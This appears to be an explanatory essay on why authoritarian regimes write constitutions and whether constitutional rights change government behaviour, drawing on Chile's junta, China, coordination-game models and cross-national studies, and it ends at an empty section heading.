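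*Dictators as Founding Fathers* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2012) theorizes that when a coalition has just taken power, the group that put the ruler there, such as the army or a party, can't be sure he won't turn on it. A constitution lets the group write down its own rights and gives it something definite to defend. Ruling coalitions that adopt a constitution should therefore last longer than those that don't.

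They tested this with new data on constitutions that Latin American autocracies adopted between 1950 and 2002. They found that coalitions that adopted and governed under a constitution survived longer. The result held when they controlled for other institutions that autocracies use, and when they compared each country only with itself over time. The main difficulty is that causation could run the other way, since a secure regime has more time to write a constitution. To address this, they used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in constitution-making caused by some outside factor. The method works only if that factor has no other effect on how long regimes last, which nobody can fully test. The study also covers only one region, and it measures how long the coalition survives rather than its leader.

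Under this theory, a constitution does protect rights, but only those of the ruling group. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the same document would promise free speech to ordinary citizens.

### Pinochet's junta

Chile is the best-documented case of a dictatorship bound by rules it wrote itself. On September 11, 1973, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police overthrew President Salvador Allende and formed a ruling council, or junta. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros uses verbatim transcripts of the junta's secret meetings to dispute most accounts of the regime, which describe it as the personal rule of the army commander, General Augusto Pinochet, and the 1980 constitution as his tool for staying in power.

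In 1974 and 1975 Chile's junta set rules for its own exercise of power. Pinochet became president, but the junta kept the power to make laws and had to act unanimously, so any commander could block a law. When Pinochet later tried to take over lawmaking, the heads of the navy and air force stopped him. Barros reads the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended this conflict, and uses this to explain why it left the junta's structure unchanged.

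The generals had other motives too. Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, list four:

- They wanted permanent barriers against Marxism and permanent protection for private property.
- They wanted a vote that they could present as popular support.
- Chile's courts and businesses were used to working under law, and even some of the regime's supporters wanted it to have a legal basis.
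- Foreign governments were pressing for change after the secret police murdered Orlando Letelier, an exiled former foreign minister, in Washington in 1976.

So a single constitution could serve as display, a statement of goals, a promise to investors and a set of rules for the rulers.

The permanent part of Chile's 1980 constitution provided for elections and civilian government and would take full effect around 1990. Until then, temporary clauses kept Pinochet and the junta in office and allowed the government to detain people without trial, exile them and restrict speech and association. The junta put the text to a vote in September 1980, with political parties banned, no electoral register and its own appointees counting the ballots. The official result was 67 percent in favor. When the constitution took effect in March 1981, opponents saw it as a façade, and Barros (2002) agrees in *Even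 Custom Shoes Bind* that military rule continued behind it.

But the constitution stopped the junta from amending it alone and required a new Constitutional Tribunal to review the laws that filled in its details. A temporary clause required a yes-or-no plebiscite on whether the junta's candidate should be president for another eight years. The junta drafted a bill that would have let the vote take place before the independent electoral court was running, which the temporary clauses seemed to allow. In September 1985 the tribunal rejected the bill, although the regime had appointed all its members. In April 1988 the tribunal ordered the government to guarantee equal campaign publicity for both sides.

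Most of the opposition decided to fight the plebiscite under the regime's rules. On October 5, 1988, with Pinochet as the candidate, 54.7 percent voted no and 43 percent voted yes. According to *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a declassified US Defense Intelligence Agency report, Pinochet had a document ready that night that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, refused to agree, and so did two other junta members whom Pinochet asked next. The agency marked the report as not finally evaluated.

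The constitution was only one of the constraints on Pinochet. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, describes how American officials warned the regime not to cancel the vote and how a US-funded organization helped pay for an independent count. An informant told the CIA that the police had refused an order that could have led to street clashes and given Pinochet a pretext to act. Montes and Vial add that he had expected to win and could not afford economic sanctions. These pressures help explain why he accepted defeat, but the 1988 vote took place because the constitution required it. After losing, he relied on the constitution's terms to stay in office until March 1990.

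Barros concludes that written limits can hold under a dictatorship only if power within the ruling group is divided. The commanders' veto restrained Pinochet when they disagreed with him. It did not protect the people the regime persecuted, because no law or court constrained the junta when it was united. An official commission later counted nearly 3,000 people murdered, including about 1,000 who disappeared.

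### Appeals to the text in China

Chile's opposition had a voting date, a tribunal and a divided junta to work with, while Chinese reformers have had little besides the text of their constitution. Their most notable success came in 2003, after a young designer named Sun Zhigang died in police custody in Guangzhou. Three legal scholars petitioned the national legislature, arguing that the rules the police had used to detain him were unconstitutional. The government abolished the rules within weeks, though the legislature never ruled on the argument.

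Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party in November 2012 and soon gave a speech praising the constitution and calling for its implementation. Prominent intellectuals and publications took him at his word and urged the party to enforce the constitution it already had, as Albert reported in early 2013. This was a careful way to ask for political freedom, because it is hard to accuse people of subversion for quoting the country's highest law. One of the leading figures, Peking University law professor Zhang Qianfan, had argued that the constitution had no meaningful mechanism for enforcing it and was useful, if at all, only for improving the government's image.

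The campaign failed. In January 2013 propaganda officials rewrote a New Year editorial about constitutionalism in the newspaper *Southern Weekly*, and its journalists protested. That April the party leadership circulated an internal directive, Document No. 9, which put "Western constitutional democracy" first on a list of dangerous ideas. Xu Zhiyong, one of the three scholars behind the 2003 petition, received a four-year prison sentence in 2014 and a 14-year sentence in 2023. Zhang's constitutional law textbook disappeared from Chinese bookshops in 2019.

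Over the same years the party made a show of honoring the constitution. It created a national Constitution Day in 2014 and had officials swear an oath to the document from 2016. In 2018 the legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit. The constitution still promises free speech and a free press, but the party punished people who treated that promise as binding. Reformers had no independent body to appeal to, whereas Egyptians could for a time take such claims to their constitutional court.

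### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to different expectations about when rulers write promises and which ones they keep.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Rulers add rights when foreign or domestic pressure rises | Egypt in 2005 fits; North Korea's hidden constitution does not |
| Rules for the ruling group | New coalitions adopt constitutions early, keep the rules that divide power and last longer | The Latin American study and Chile both fit |
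| Statement of goals | Practice moves toward the promise as the government gains money and capacity | Mexican land reform fits; speech rights in most dictatorships do not |
| Promise to investors | Rulers keep promises about property while breaking those about politics | No direct test among dictatorships alone |
| Copying | Very different governments adopt the same rights | Similar shares promise the right to form parties, but monarchies and military regimes promise fewer rights |

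Display and copying are the hardest motives to separate. A drafter who copies rights because respected countries have them is doing both, and either motive would produce a long, conventional list that the government ignores. Goals and display also look the same at first, because a government that means to redistribute land in 20 years and one that never will can write identical clauses. Only their later conduct distinguishes them, and by then a different government may be in charge.

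Drafting records would be the most helpful evidence of why rulers write down these rights, because they can show what rulers said to one another in private. Few dictatorships leave any, but Chile's junta taped its meetings. Barros read the transcripts in the early 1990s, borrowing them from a retired officer.

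## Why would a government that could break its constitution obey it?

In October 1988 Pinochet reportedly wanted to override the plebiscite he had just lost, but the other members of the junta refused to help him. Many economists and political scientists use refusals like this to explain constitutional government in general. They argue that a government that could break its constitution obeys it when it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. A rule that holds for this reason, with no outside enforcer, is called self-enforcing.

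Lawyers often answer that courts make governments obey, but Levinson points out in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that this leaves open why governments obey courts. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels." Thomas Hobbes raised the same difficulty in 1651 when he argued that a sovereign who makes the laws can repeal any law that troubles him. Madison predicted in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written ban would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, and President Lincoln suspended it in 1861.

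### A ruler and two groups

The best-known account of self-enforcing limits on government is the political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). It treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, who have to act together against a ruler but have different interests in doing so.

In a simple model, a ruler can take 3 units from group A. He falls from power only if A and another group, B, both resist, and a group that resists loses 1 unit whether or not he falls. If he falls, A keeps its 3 units. The table shows what each group loses.

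| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses 0 |
| A gives in | A loses 3, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses 0 |

If they play only once, B does better by staying out whatever A does, because the ruler has taken nothing from it. A would then lose 4 by resisting alone and 3 by giving in, so it gives in. The ruler can foresee this and takes the 3. If the groups had resisted together, they would have lost 2 between them instead of 3. A could offer to pay B for its help, but once the ruler had gone, nobody could make A keep its word.

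The ruler gains by targeting one group at a time. If he took 3 from both groups at once, each would resist as long as it expected the other to, because it would lose 1 by resisting and 3 by giving in. Each would also give in if it expected the other to.

In reality, rulers and groups deal with each other year after year, and B may be the next victim. Suppose B believes that if the ruler gets away with robbing A, there is a 0.1 chance each year that he will take 3 from B. B's expected loss is then 0.3 a year. Suppose also that B counts a loss next year as 0.9 of the same loss today, a loss in two years as 0.81, and so on. Added up over all future years, the expected loss is

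0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.3 × 9 = 2.7

This is more than the cost of resisting, so B helps A. If the yearly chance is only 0.02, the expected loss is 0.06 × 9 = 0.54, and B stays out. The break-even yearly chance is about 0.037. B also stays out if it is less patient. If it counts next year's loss as only 0.7 of today's, the expected loss at a yearly chance of 0.1 is just 0.7.

A ruler can safely violate the constitutional rights of people whose treatment worries no one else. Doing so becomes risky only if other groups see the victims' fate as a warning and expect one another to act.

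### What a written text adds

If B resists and A does not, B gives up 1 and gains nothing. With a future loss of 2.7 at stake, resisting is worthwhile for B only if it thinks A is more than about 37 percent likely to resist too. A has to make a similar guess about B.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who need to coordinate without an agreed plan tend to settle on whatever stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. Two friends who have to meet in a city but have not chosen a place may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. A written constitution can provide a focal point for resistance. People disagree about when a president has ruled for too long, and one who stays a little longer each time may never give them a clear occasion to act together. If the text allows two terms, everyone can see when he tries for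 a third, and everyone knows that the others can see it.

In October 2014 Burkina Faso's president, Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years, tried to change the constitutional term limit so he could run again. Crowds stormed and burned the parliament building on the day of the planned vote, and he resigned the next day. The limit had given people who disagreed about much else a date and a reason to protest. When China's legislature removed the presidency's term limit in 2018, no comparable protests followed. The Chinese text was just as clear, but people could not organize against the change.

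A vague rule is a worse focal point. If a constitution protects speech "within the limits of the law," two groups may honestly disagree about whether an arrest violated it. Even a clear rule protects only what it covers. *Missing Discussions* (2023), a study of why Islamic political thought developed no theory of institutional limits on rulers, gives the example of a divine law that fixes a tax at 10 percent but may not fully specify how the ruler can spend the revenue.

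*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) argues that drafters often write such rules after a crisis. Its main examples include England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. English kings had attacked the Whigs, a political faction, with the support of their rivals, the Tories. When James II turned on the Tories as well, leaders of both sides invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. Parliament's Declaration of Rights then listed things that James had done and that no king could do again. In the terms of the game, the Tories had learned that they could be next, and both sides could use the Declaration to know what to watch for. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, Weingast writes that enforcement "requires the construction of a focal solution, typically through a pact."

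### Supporters who can bring the ruler down

Rulers also have to worry about the people who put them in power. Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) studies a leader who needs captains to fight his rivals but can reward them only after he wins. Once he has won, he doesn't need them until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted not to pay them, and captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

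Myerson, an economist, gives a numerical example. Treating his unit of time as a year, ruling brings in 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. Every leader has 30 captains, so each side has an even chance of winning. A captain will fight for a promise of 2.5 a year, so the ruler owes his captains 75 a year in total, or 83 percent of his income. If he pays them, the income he can expect to keep is worth 100 to him today.

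If the leader cheats his captains and their only response is to stay home when the next challenger comes, he keeps the whole 90 a year until then, which is worth 360 today. He would cheat, so nobody would join him. But if the captains meet regularly, hear at once when he cheats one of them, and can depose him on the spot, cheating is worth nothing to him and they can believe his promise. Myerson calls such a gathering a strong court. A leader gains by creating one, even though it can overthrow him, because he cannot recruit supporters without it.

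The captains must be able to talk to one another. If each captain knows only how the leader treats him, the leader in this example cannot raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains. Weingast's groups also have to know what others think before they can act. Organizations such as parties and unions give people a standing way to find out.

Myerson calls what supporters expect of their leader his "personal constitution," which can exist without a written document. A written constitution constrains a leader if breaking it would look to his supporters like cheating one of them. Myerson thinks this is most likely if the leader regularly proclaimed his obedience to the constitution while he was winning their trust. Supporters then take a violation as a sign that his other promises are worthless too.

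By the same reasoning, a leader can cheat people whom the court regards as aliens without losing the court's trust. Chile's junta worked this way.

Stalin is harder to fit into Myerson's theory, since he killed many of his own senior supporters and still ruled until his death. Myerson answers that a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him, and he treats such regimes as exceptions in which early supporters failed to foresee what their leader would do. His model therefore explains how leaders win power better than how they behave once they can rule by fear.

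### Institutions and the people invested in them

Madison distrusted lists of rights, so he relied on the design of the government. He wanted to give power to people whose interests would lead them to defend the constitution. Levinson argues that this works only if those people's interests continue to match the constitution's aims, and if the institutions that give them power are hard to overturn. Madison did not explain why a senate or a federal system would be harder to overturn than a right.

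Levinson argues that institutions can become entrenched as people come to depend on them. For example, parties plan their campaigns around the electoral system, lawyers learn the courts' procedures, and regional politicians build careers in regional governments. Even people who dislike some of an institution's decisions would lose something if it were abolished. A party that loses a vote may also win the next one under the same rules, but a rule that fixes the outcome gives the losers no such chance. This may be why structures tend to last longer than promises of particular outcomes.

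New democracies often have to win over people who could still destroy them. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast argue in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that democracy lasts when each side can punish the other for breaking the bargain. They note that many successful transitions to democracy gave the old elite extra seats or a veto over the majority. Chile's 1980 constitution included appointed senators, who remained until a 2005 reform. Weingast observes that successful constitutions "lower the stakes of politics," since people who can accept losing an election have less reason to fight over it.

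Groups with a stake in the rules can also defend bad ones. The appointed senators helped keep the armed forces loyal to the new order, but they also gave power to unelected allies of the old regime.

### Tests and objections

The main weakness of the theory is that it allows many equilibria, meaning patterns of behavior in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. In the repeated game with a yearly chance of 0.1, joint resistance is an equilibrium, but so is both groups always giving in, because neither gains by resisting alone. The theory can therefore explain both an uprising and the lack of one. Myerson accepts that culture and history decide which equilibrium people settle on.

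A lack of protest is also hard to interpret. *Guarding the Guardians*, a paper on how power and resources come to be shared, presents a model in which rebellions never occur in equilibrium, but the threat of them still determines who gets what. So a country may be calm because its government is afraid to break the rules, or because its people have no hope of stopping it. Compliance scores help to distinguish these two cases.

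Researchers can use laboratory games to test the theory's predictions about what makes resistance more likely. Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, had people play a game like Weingast's, with one leader and two subordinates. Repeating the game was "far from sufficient" to stop leaders from exploiting subordinates, but communication between the subordinates was critical. Rates of exploitation and resistance were the same when a small group took the place of each player. These results support the theory's emphasis on coordination, but they don't show how much communication would help people who risk prison, because a laboratory leader can't arrest anyone.

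Under the theory, a ruler can also abuse a minority with the majority's support. Suppose that in the example the ruler takes 3 from A every year and gives 1 of it to B. B's share is worth 10 over time, counting this year's payment. Even if B still believes there is a 10 percent chance each year that the ruler will turn on it, its expected loss from that risk is only 2.7. Helping A would make sense for B only if it put that chance above about 41 percent a year. The constitution can stay in force for everyone else, and the ruler stays popular.

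Similarly, from about 1890, Southern states in the US took the vote from most of their Black citizens, although the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting. National majorities tolerated this until the 1960s. Over the same decades, elections took place on schedule and defeated presidents left office. *Rights and Votes* (Levinson 2012) describes how the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had to decide whether to put its resources into access to the ballot or into stronger legal rights. Levinson notes that most scholars think voting power is more durable than rights, because a group with votes can defend itself. However, a small minority can still be outvoted every time, even if all its members can vote.

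Another objection is that people sometimes obey the law because they think they should. Chafetz, replying to Levinson, argues that Levinson overlooks political morality, and that people are committed to a constitution partly because they feel a duty to accept the community's decisions. Seidman (2012), in *Parchment and Obligation*, draws the opposite lesson from Levinson and argues that people should give up the "myth of constitutional obligation." Marletta, in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown*, describes breakdown purely in terms of incentives, arguing that the constitution stops coordinating political actors once they think they no longer benefit from complying.

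Sincere belief and self-interest are hard to separate because an official who obeys may have both motives. They also reinforce each other. A ruler who cares nothing for the law still has to consider the colonel who does, since the ruler could lose office if the colonel refuses an illegal order. The theory can explain why the ruler would take that refusal into account, but not why the colonel is willing to risk his career.

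### The assumption of dependence

All these arguments assume that the ruler needs the cooperation of people who can withdraw it. Weingast's game includes this assumption by having the ruler fall if both groups resist. If joint resistance had only a one in three chance of success, B's expected benefit from helping would drop from 2.7 to 0.9, and B would stay out. If resistance had no chance, even the clearest written rule would make no difference.

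Grossman's *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002) finds that a constitution can settle a dispute peacefully when no party has a big advantage in a civil conflict. In Myerson's model, a leader needs captains because he faces repeated challenges. As those challenges become very rare, a leader whose supporters cannot depose him can recruit almost nobody, because his promises to them are not credible. A tyrant like Stalin could still rule through fear, but he needed people to carry out the arrests.

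A king who needed his subjects' taxes and military service had to bargain with them, while a ruler with oil revenue and foreign troops could rely on them much less. Myerson notes that from ancient Greece to modern Europe, states often extended political rights because war forced them to win the loyalty of larger armies. He presents this as a historical pattern and does not test it. If he is right, rulers granted rights partly because they needed many people to fight, and someone who controls advanced AI might not need them.

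## Does writing a right into a constitution change what a government does?

Spain's 1978 constitution bans torture, and Spanish police treated prisoners much better in the following decades than they had under Franco. The ban may have contributed to this, but Franco had died three years earlier, and the end of his regime produced both the constitution and a new kind of government, which might have treated prisoners better even without the ban.

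Comparing countries that have a right in their constitution with countries that don't runs into a selection problem. States that already respect a right lose little by writing it down, so they may be the ones that do, and the right will then look effective even if it does nothing. A right can also look less effective than it is, because countries often ban torture just after a regime that practiced it, when the same officers may still be in their jobs. Chilton and Versteeg, introducing a set of recent studies, concede that none has solved this problem. They call the relationship between constitutional provisions and outcomes "deeply endogenous", meaning that each may shape the other or that the same forces may drive both.

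Researchers cannot randomly assign constitutions to countries, so they adjust for income and democracy, compare a country with itself before and after a change, or compare adopters with similar countries that did not adopt. None of these methods deals well with events that coincide with a new constitution, such as the fall of a dictator.

Citizens' values seem to be a weaker source of selection than expected. Versteeg, in *Unpopular Constitutionalism*, compared the rights that 90 countries chose between 1981 and 2010 with nearly half a million survey responses about what their citizens value, and found little correspondence. The countries that write down a right are therefore not necessarily those whose people care about it most. Selection could still come from the politicians who approve the text.

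### Early studies

In *"Constitutional Promises" and Repressive Reality* (1996), the political scientist Christian Davenport studied 39 countries from 1948 to 1982. A few types of clause, including guarantees of a free press, were associated with less repression, but most made no detectable difference. Linda Camp Keith's *Constitutional Provisions for Individual Human Rights* (2002) examined political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment from 1977 to 1996. Guarantees of fair and public trials were associated with less abuse, while guarantees of freedoms such as speech and assembly generally were not.

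Testing many clauses raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, which allows a 5 percent chance of a false positive per test, a researcher who tests ten useless clauses has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that seems to work. Both studies also had to rely largely on adjusting for factors such as democracy and wealth. A country that guarantees public trials probably had working courts before it wrote the guarantee, and those courts, rather than the guarantee, may protect prisoners.

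### Torture, health and education

Chilton and Versteeg addressed selection more directly in *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* (2015). They used the rest of each constitution to estimate how inclined a country was to make commitments of this kind, then compared countries that banned torture with similarly inclined countries that did not. They also used torture data that corrects for the rising standards of human rights monitors. Neither this method nor more conventional ones produced any evidence that the bans had significantly or meaningfully reduced torture.

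One weakness of the method is that a dictatorship can copy a democracy's list of rights and look equally committed on paper, though this would matter less if bans had large effects. The result also fits Weingast's account of why rulers get away with abuse, because the victims of police torture are often isolated suspects whose treatment alarms few people.

Rights to public services have done no better. Bjørnskov and Mchangama's *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?* (2019) followed 160 countries from 1960 to 2010 as some adopted constitutional rights to education, health and social security. It found no robust benefits, and some adverse medium-term effects on education, inflation and civil rights. Outcomes such as life expectancy respond slowly and depend on much besides the government. Chilton and Versteeg's *Rights without Resources* (2017) is a more direct test because it looks at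 spending, which a government can change within a year. Rights to health care and education did not meaningfully increase spending on either.

People nevertheless put a lot of hope in constitutional rights. In Chile, politicians and academics spent years blaming inequality partly on the constitution's limited social rights. Chilton, Eyzaguirre and Versteeg dispute that claim in *Social rights scapegoating*. Expanding social rights was a major aim of the country's failed attempt to replace its constitution.

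### New constitutions and amendments

Whole constitutions may matter even if single clauses do not. To test this, Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues ran an event study, lining up countries by the year of a constitutional change and following each one's compliance score from five years before it to five years after. They compared each country with its own average and removed worldwide movements such as the jump around 1990. If the new text makes a difference, the score should depart from its earlier path only after the change. If the score was already climbing before the change, whatever caused the climb may also have led to the new constitution.

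An early version of the study covered 175 countries since 1900. Compliance rose after new constitutions for all four groups of rules, while amendments had almost no lasting effect. In the year after a new constitution, the compliance score grew by 0.061 standard deviations more than it otherwise would have. An amendment brought a gain of 0.012 in its own year and a loss of 0.010 three years later. Moving to democracy brought a gain of about 0.2, roughly three times the gain from a new constitution.

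The results depended heavily on the political setting. Countries that were autocracies after the change showed no significant improvement. Stable democracies kept improving at their old pace, and only countries becoming democracies clearly departed from their earlier trend. According to a summary by Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues, the 2025 version, which covers 171 countries between 1951 and 2020, reports durable improvements in democracies and small, short-lived ones elsewhere.

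The gain in the early version is modest. The estimates for the adoption year and the next five years add up to 0.023, because the score dipped in the adoption year, although that dip is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The countries that improved most clearly did so while they were also getting a new kind of government. The study adjusts for changes in democracy, but a democracy index cannot capture everything that changes when a dictatorship ends.

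The database's half point for omitted rules also causes a problem here. If a government already allows peaceful protest and a new constitution adds freedom of assembly, the score for that rule rises from 0.5 to 1 although the police have done nothing differently. Using plain averages, one such rule would raise a country's standardized score by about 0.14, more than twice the estimated gain. New constitutions add more than one of the 14 rules on average, and Metelska-Szaniawska and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that governments don't improve their scores by deleting inconvenient promises. But some of the improvement could come from governments promising what they were already doing. New promises that a government breaks would lower the score, and the published averages don't separate the two effects.

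Who writes the constitution may matter too. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) argue that new constitutions strengthen liberal democracy when rival political groups agree on them, and that the gains may fade once the balance between those groups shifts. They found support for this in constitutions from 1900 to 2015.

### Clauses with a penalty

Gutmann and colleagues tested whether particular features of a constitution go with higher compliance. They compared the same country under texts with and without each feature, holding constant how many of the 14 rules the text contained. The last column of the table gives the approximate 95 percent range, calculated from their published margins of error.

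| Feature of the constitution | Share of country-years | Difference in compliance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows dismissal of the head of state or government for violating it | 25% | 0.467 | 0.16 to 0.77 |
| Requires officials to swear an oath to uphold it | 81% | 0.074 | −0.20 to 0.35 |
| Names a foreign model | 2% | −0.965 | −2.00 to 0.07 |
| Length (logarithm of word count) | all | −0.107 | −0.30 to 0.09 |

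Only the result for dismissal clauses is statistically significant. A difference of 0.467 standard deviations is about an eighth of the range of scores in the database, which is large for a single clause. In *Watch out for words*, Lewkowicz, Fałkowski and colleagues (2024) similarly found that shorter constitutions and more emphasis on punishing violations were associated with higher compliance, while the results on precise wording were mixed.

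A dismissal clause could make it easier for legislators to act together by specifying what they are entitled to do and when, whereas an oath only adds a promise to keep other promises. Selection could also explain the difference, since a leader who accepts a dismissal clause has probably already lost the power to refuse it. Gutmann and colleagues suggest that future research should recheck these results with a stronger design.

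### Long lists of rights

Chilton and Versteeg argue that adding rights to a constitution can do damage, a problem they call rights inflation. A government with a limited budget cannot satisfy dozens of rights at once, so it chooses among them after adopting the constitution, and the whole list begins to look aspirational. Rights also conflict, and a longer list gives a government more opportunities to violate one in the name of another. Citizens then find it harder to agree that a violation has happened, and in Weingast's theory they must agree on this before they can resist together.

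Chilton and Versteeg counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained. They measured government conduct with the Human Rights Score, an index that combines several datasets, mainly on killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Unlike the compliance score, it cannot rise just because a constitution's text has changed. Across 198 countries from 1946 to 2018, countries with more constitutional rights had worse scores after adjustment for income, population and democracy. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile in the number of rights was associated with a fall in the score from 0.39 to −0.14.

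Their event study then compared the 23 new constitutions that listed 55 or more rights with the 73 that listed fewer. The two groups followed similar paths in the five years before adoption, so the longer lists were apparently not a reaction to worsening abuse. Over the following ten years, the group with longer lists had scores about 0.3 standard deviations lower. The estimate was negative at all 41 cutoffs they tried between long and short lists, and statistically significant when the cutoff was at about the 65th percentile or above.

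This is better evidence than a comparison of countries at one moment, but 23 constitutions is a small sample, and an unmeasured cause could have affected both the lists of rights and the abuses. For example, a president who wants more power might offer voters a long list of rights to get a constitution approved. The longest list is in Ecuador's 2008 constitution, which contains 84 rights and also let the sitting president, Rafael Correa, run again. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that they cannot rule out such causes.

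Gutmann and colleagues found no sign of rights inflation in their data. Over time, a country's compliance was, if anything, slightly higher when its constitution contained more of the 14 rules. But their count excludes most of the newer rights that Chilton and Versteeg worry about, and the coding problem described above could hide some harm to compliance.

### Russia's 1993 constitution

Chilton and Versteeg studied Russia, whose 1993 constitution is in the top quarter for number of rights, to see how a long list of rights might be misused. One of the two researchers did about 40 interviews in Moscow and Kazan in 2017.

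In 2012 three members of the punk group Pussy Riot performed a protest song against Vladimir Putin in a Moscow cathedral. Guards stopped them after about 40 seconds, and a court sentenced the main performers to two years in penal colonies, describing the performance as an attack on believers' constitutional right to worship. Russia's legislature then made offending religious feelings a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. In 2017 legislators decriminalized first-time domestic battery that did not put the victim in hospital, and defended this as protecting the family. A year later they made lessons in minority languages voluntary, citing pupils' freedom to choose.

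The case shows that officials use some rights as excuses for violating others, but not that a shorter list of rights would have stopped them. Freedom of religion appears in almost every list, however short, so the court could have given the same reasons in the Pussy Riot case under a much shorter constitution. Russian legislators also rely on a general clause that lets them restrict rights for the sake of morality, health or state security. Protection of the family and freedom of choice in education are better examples of excuses that a longer list adds, because many older constitutions lack them.

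The timing also fits badly. Russia's average Human Rights Score fell from about −1.20 in the five years before the constitution to about −1.80 in the ten years after it, but the main examples of rights used against other rights come from 2012 and later. Two wars in Chechnya during that first decade probably explain much of the fall.

### Whether voters punish violations

Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 Chileans in August 2022, about three weeks before the referendum on the draft constitution, to find out whether ordinary people see any drawback in a long list of rights. Of those asked directly, 76.8 percent said that more constitutional rights were better. In an experiment within the survey, respondents imagined a country that already had a right to health care or to gender equality and was about to add 5, 10, 15 or 20 other rights. On average they expected the existing right to fare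 slightly better, and the number of additions made little difference. Most Chileans went on to reject the draft, so these answers didn't simply reflect enthusiasm for that text. The survey doesn't show whether people's beliefs about rights are correct.

A constitution can restrain a government through public opinion only if people care that an act is unconstitutional. For *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis* (2023), Chilton, Cope and colleagues surveyed more than 11,600 people in the United States, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China about policies that restricted liberties soon after the Covid-19 pandemic began. They told a random share of respondents that legal experts thought the policies might be unconstitutional. Large majorities supported the policies in all six countries, and the warning had little effect on that support. Its effect was largest in Israel, which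 was under lockdown at the time, and in China it increased support for several policies.

Gutmann, Sarel and Voigt give a somewhat more hopeful answer in *Measuring Constitutional Loyalty* (2025). They surveyed people in 53 countries in 2021 and measured constitutional loyalty by how much support for pandemic policies depended on whether the policies were constitutional. Support was lower for measures that would violate the constitution. The results may differ from the earlier study's because people were probably more frightened in the first weeks of the pandemic, or because the earlier study's wording, "experts think this may be unconstitutional", is weaker than a definite violation.

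Support for merely intrusive policies in pandemic surveys also doesn't necessarily imply support for illiberal ones, which encroach on fundamental political rights. Someone may accept a curfew to slow a disease but object to a ban on opposition parties. Arceneaux (2025) draws this distinction in *Support for liberal democracy in times of crisis* and notes that research often fails to make it.

Studies of elections come closer to measuring the threat that matters to a politician, which is losing votes. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom had taken undemocratic positions. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of party and policy. A real event produced a similar result. Gallup happened to be conducting a survey when the US Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021, so researchers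 could compare answers from before and after. The attack had a limited effect on loyalty to the Republican Party, according to Dolan (2024) in *January 6 quasi-experiment reveals limited impact of anti-democratic actions*. Americans are also more tolerant of undemocratic actions when their own party holds the White House, according to PsyPost's *Americans more tolerant of anti-democratic actions*.

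Partisans who excuse their own side resemble group B in Weingast's game when the ruler gives it a share of what he takes from group A. But a small fraction of voters can decide a close election, so a weak average reaction among voters may deter a politician with a narrow majority without deterring one with a safe seat.

### What a null result proves

Many of these studies end in a null result, meaning the data cannot distinguish the effect from zero, though the effect may still be substantial. The estimate for oaths in the table above is a null result, but its range reaches 0.35, about three-quarters of the estimate for dismissal clauses. The evidence for dismissal clauses is stronger, but that doesn't prove that oaths are useless.

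Averages can also hide real effects. Suppose 100 countries ban torture, and the ban improves conduct by one point on a five-point scale in 20 of them and changes nothing in the other 80. The average improvement is 0.2 points. If the margin of error is 0.3, researchers will correctly report that they found no significant effect, even though the ban improved conduct in 20 countries.

Some clauses matter only when a crisis comes. Chile's plebiscite clause had no visible effect on military rule for most of the 1980s, but then it gave voters the chance to remove Pinochet. A study that compared conduct in the first five years would have missed this effect. A ban on torture might similarly discourage some future government from starting, which would be hard to measure because the abuses would never happen.

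These studies also can't show what would follow from deleting a right, because they mostly measure what happens when countries add one. Police may take the repeal of a torture ban as a sign that torture is now tolerated, which they would not infer from never having had a ban. People may also protest against losing a right whose adoption they hardly noticed.

The null results count against the common belief that writing a right into a constitution reliably brings a large improvement in practice. If bans on torture or rights to health care typically had large effects, studies with decades of data from many countries should have found them. This conclusion is about averages, though, and the average effect can differ between kinds of right, as it did when Chilton and Versteeg compared six of them.

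## Do rights that create organizations hold better than individual rights?

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Chilton and Versteeg studied six political rights in 186 countries: the rights to form political parties, to join unions and to associate, and the freedoms of religion, expression and movement. Party and union guarantees were associated with better treatment of parties and unions in practice. Guarantees of rights that people exercise alone, such as free movement, were associated with no detectable improvement.

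They explain this by arguing that people who use an organizational right, such as the right to form parties, create lasting organizations that can defend it. A person can use an individual right, such as free speech or freedom of movement, without forming or joining an organization. If they are right, a promise about parties or unions can become self-enforcing in a way that a promise about speech usually does not.

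### How a clause becomes a defended right

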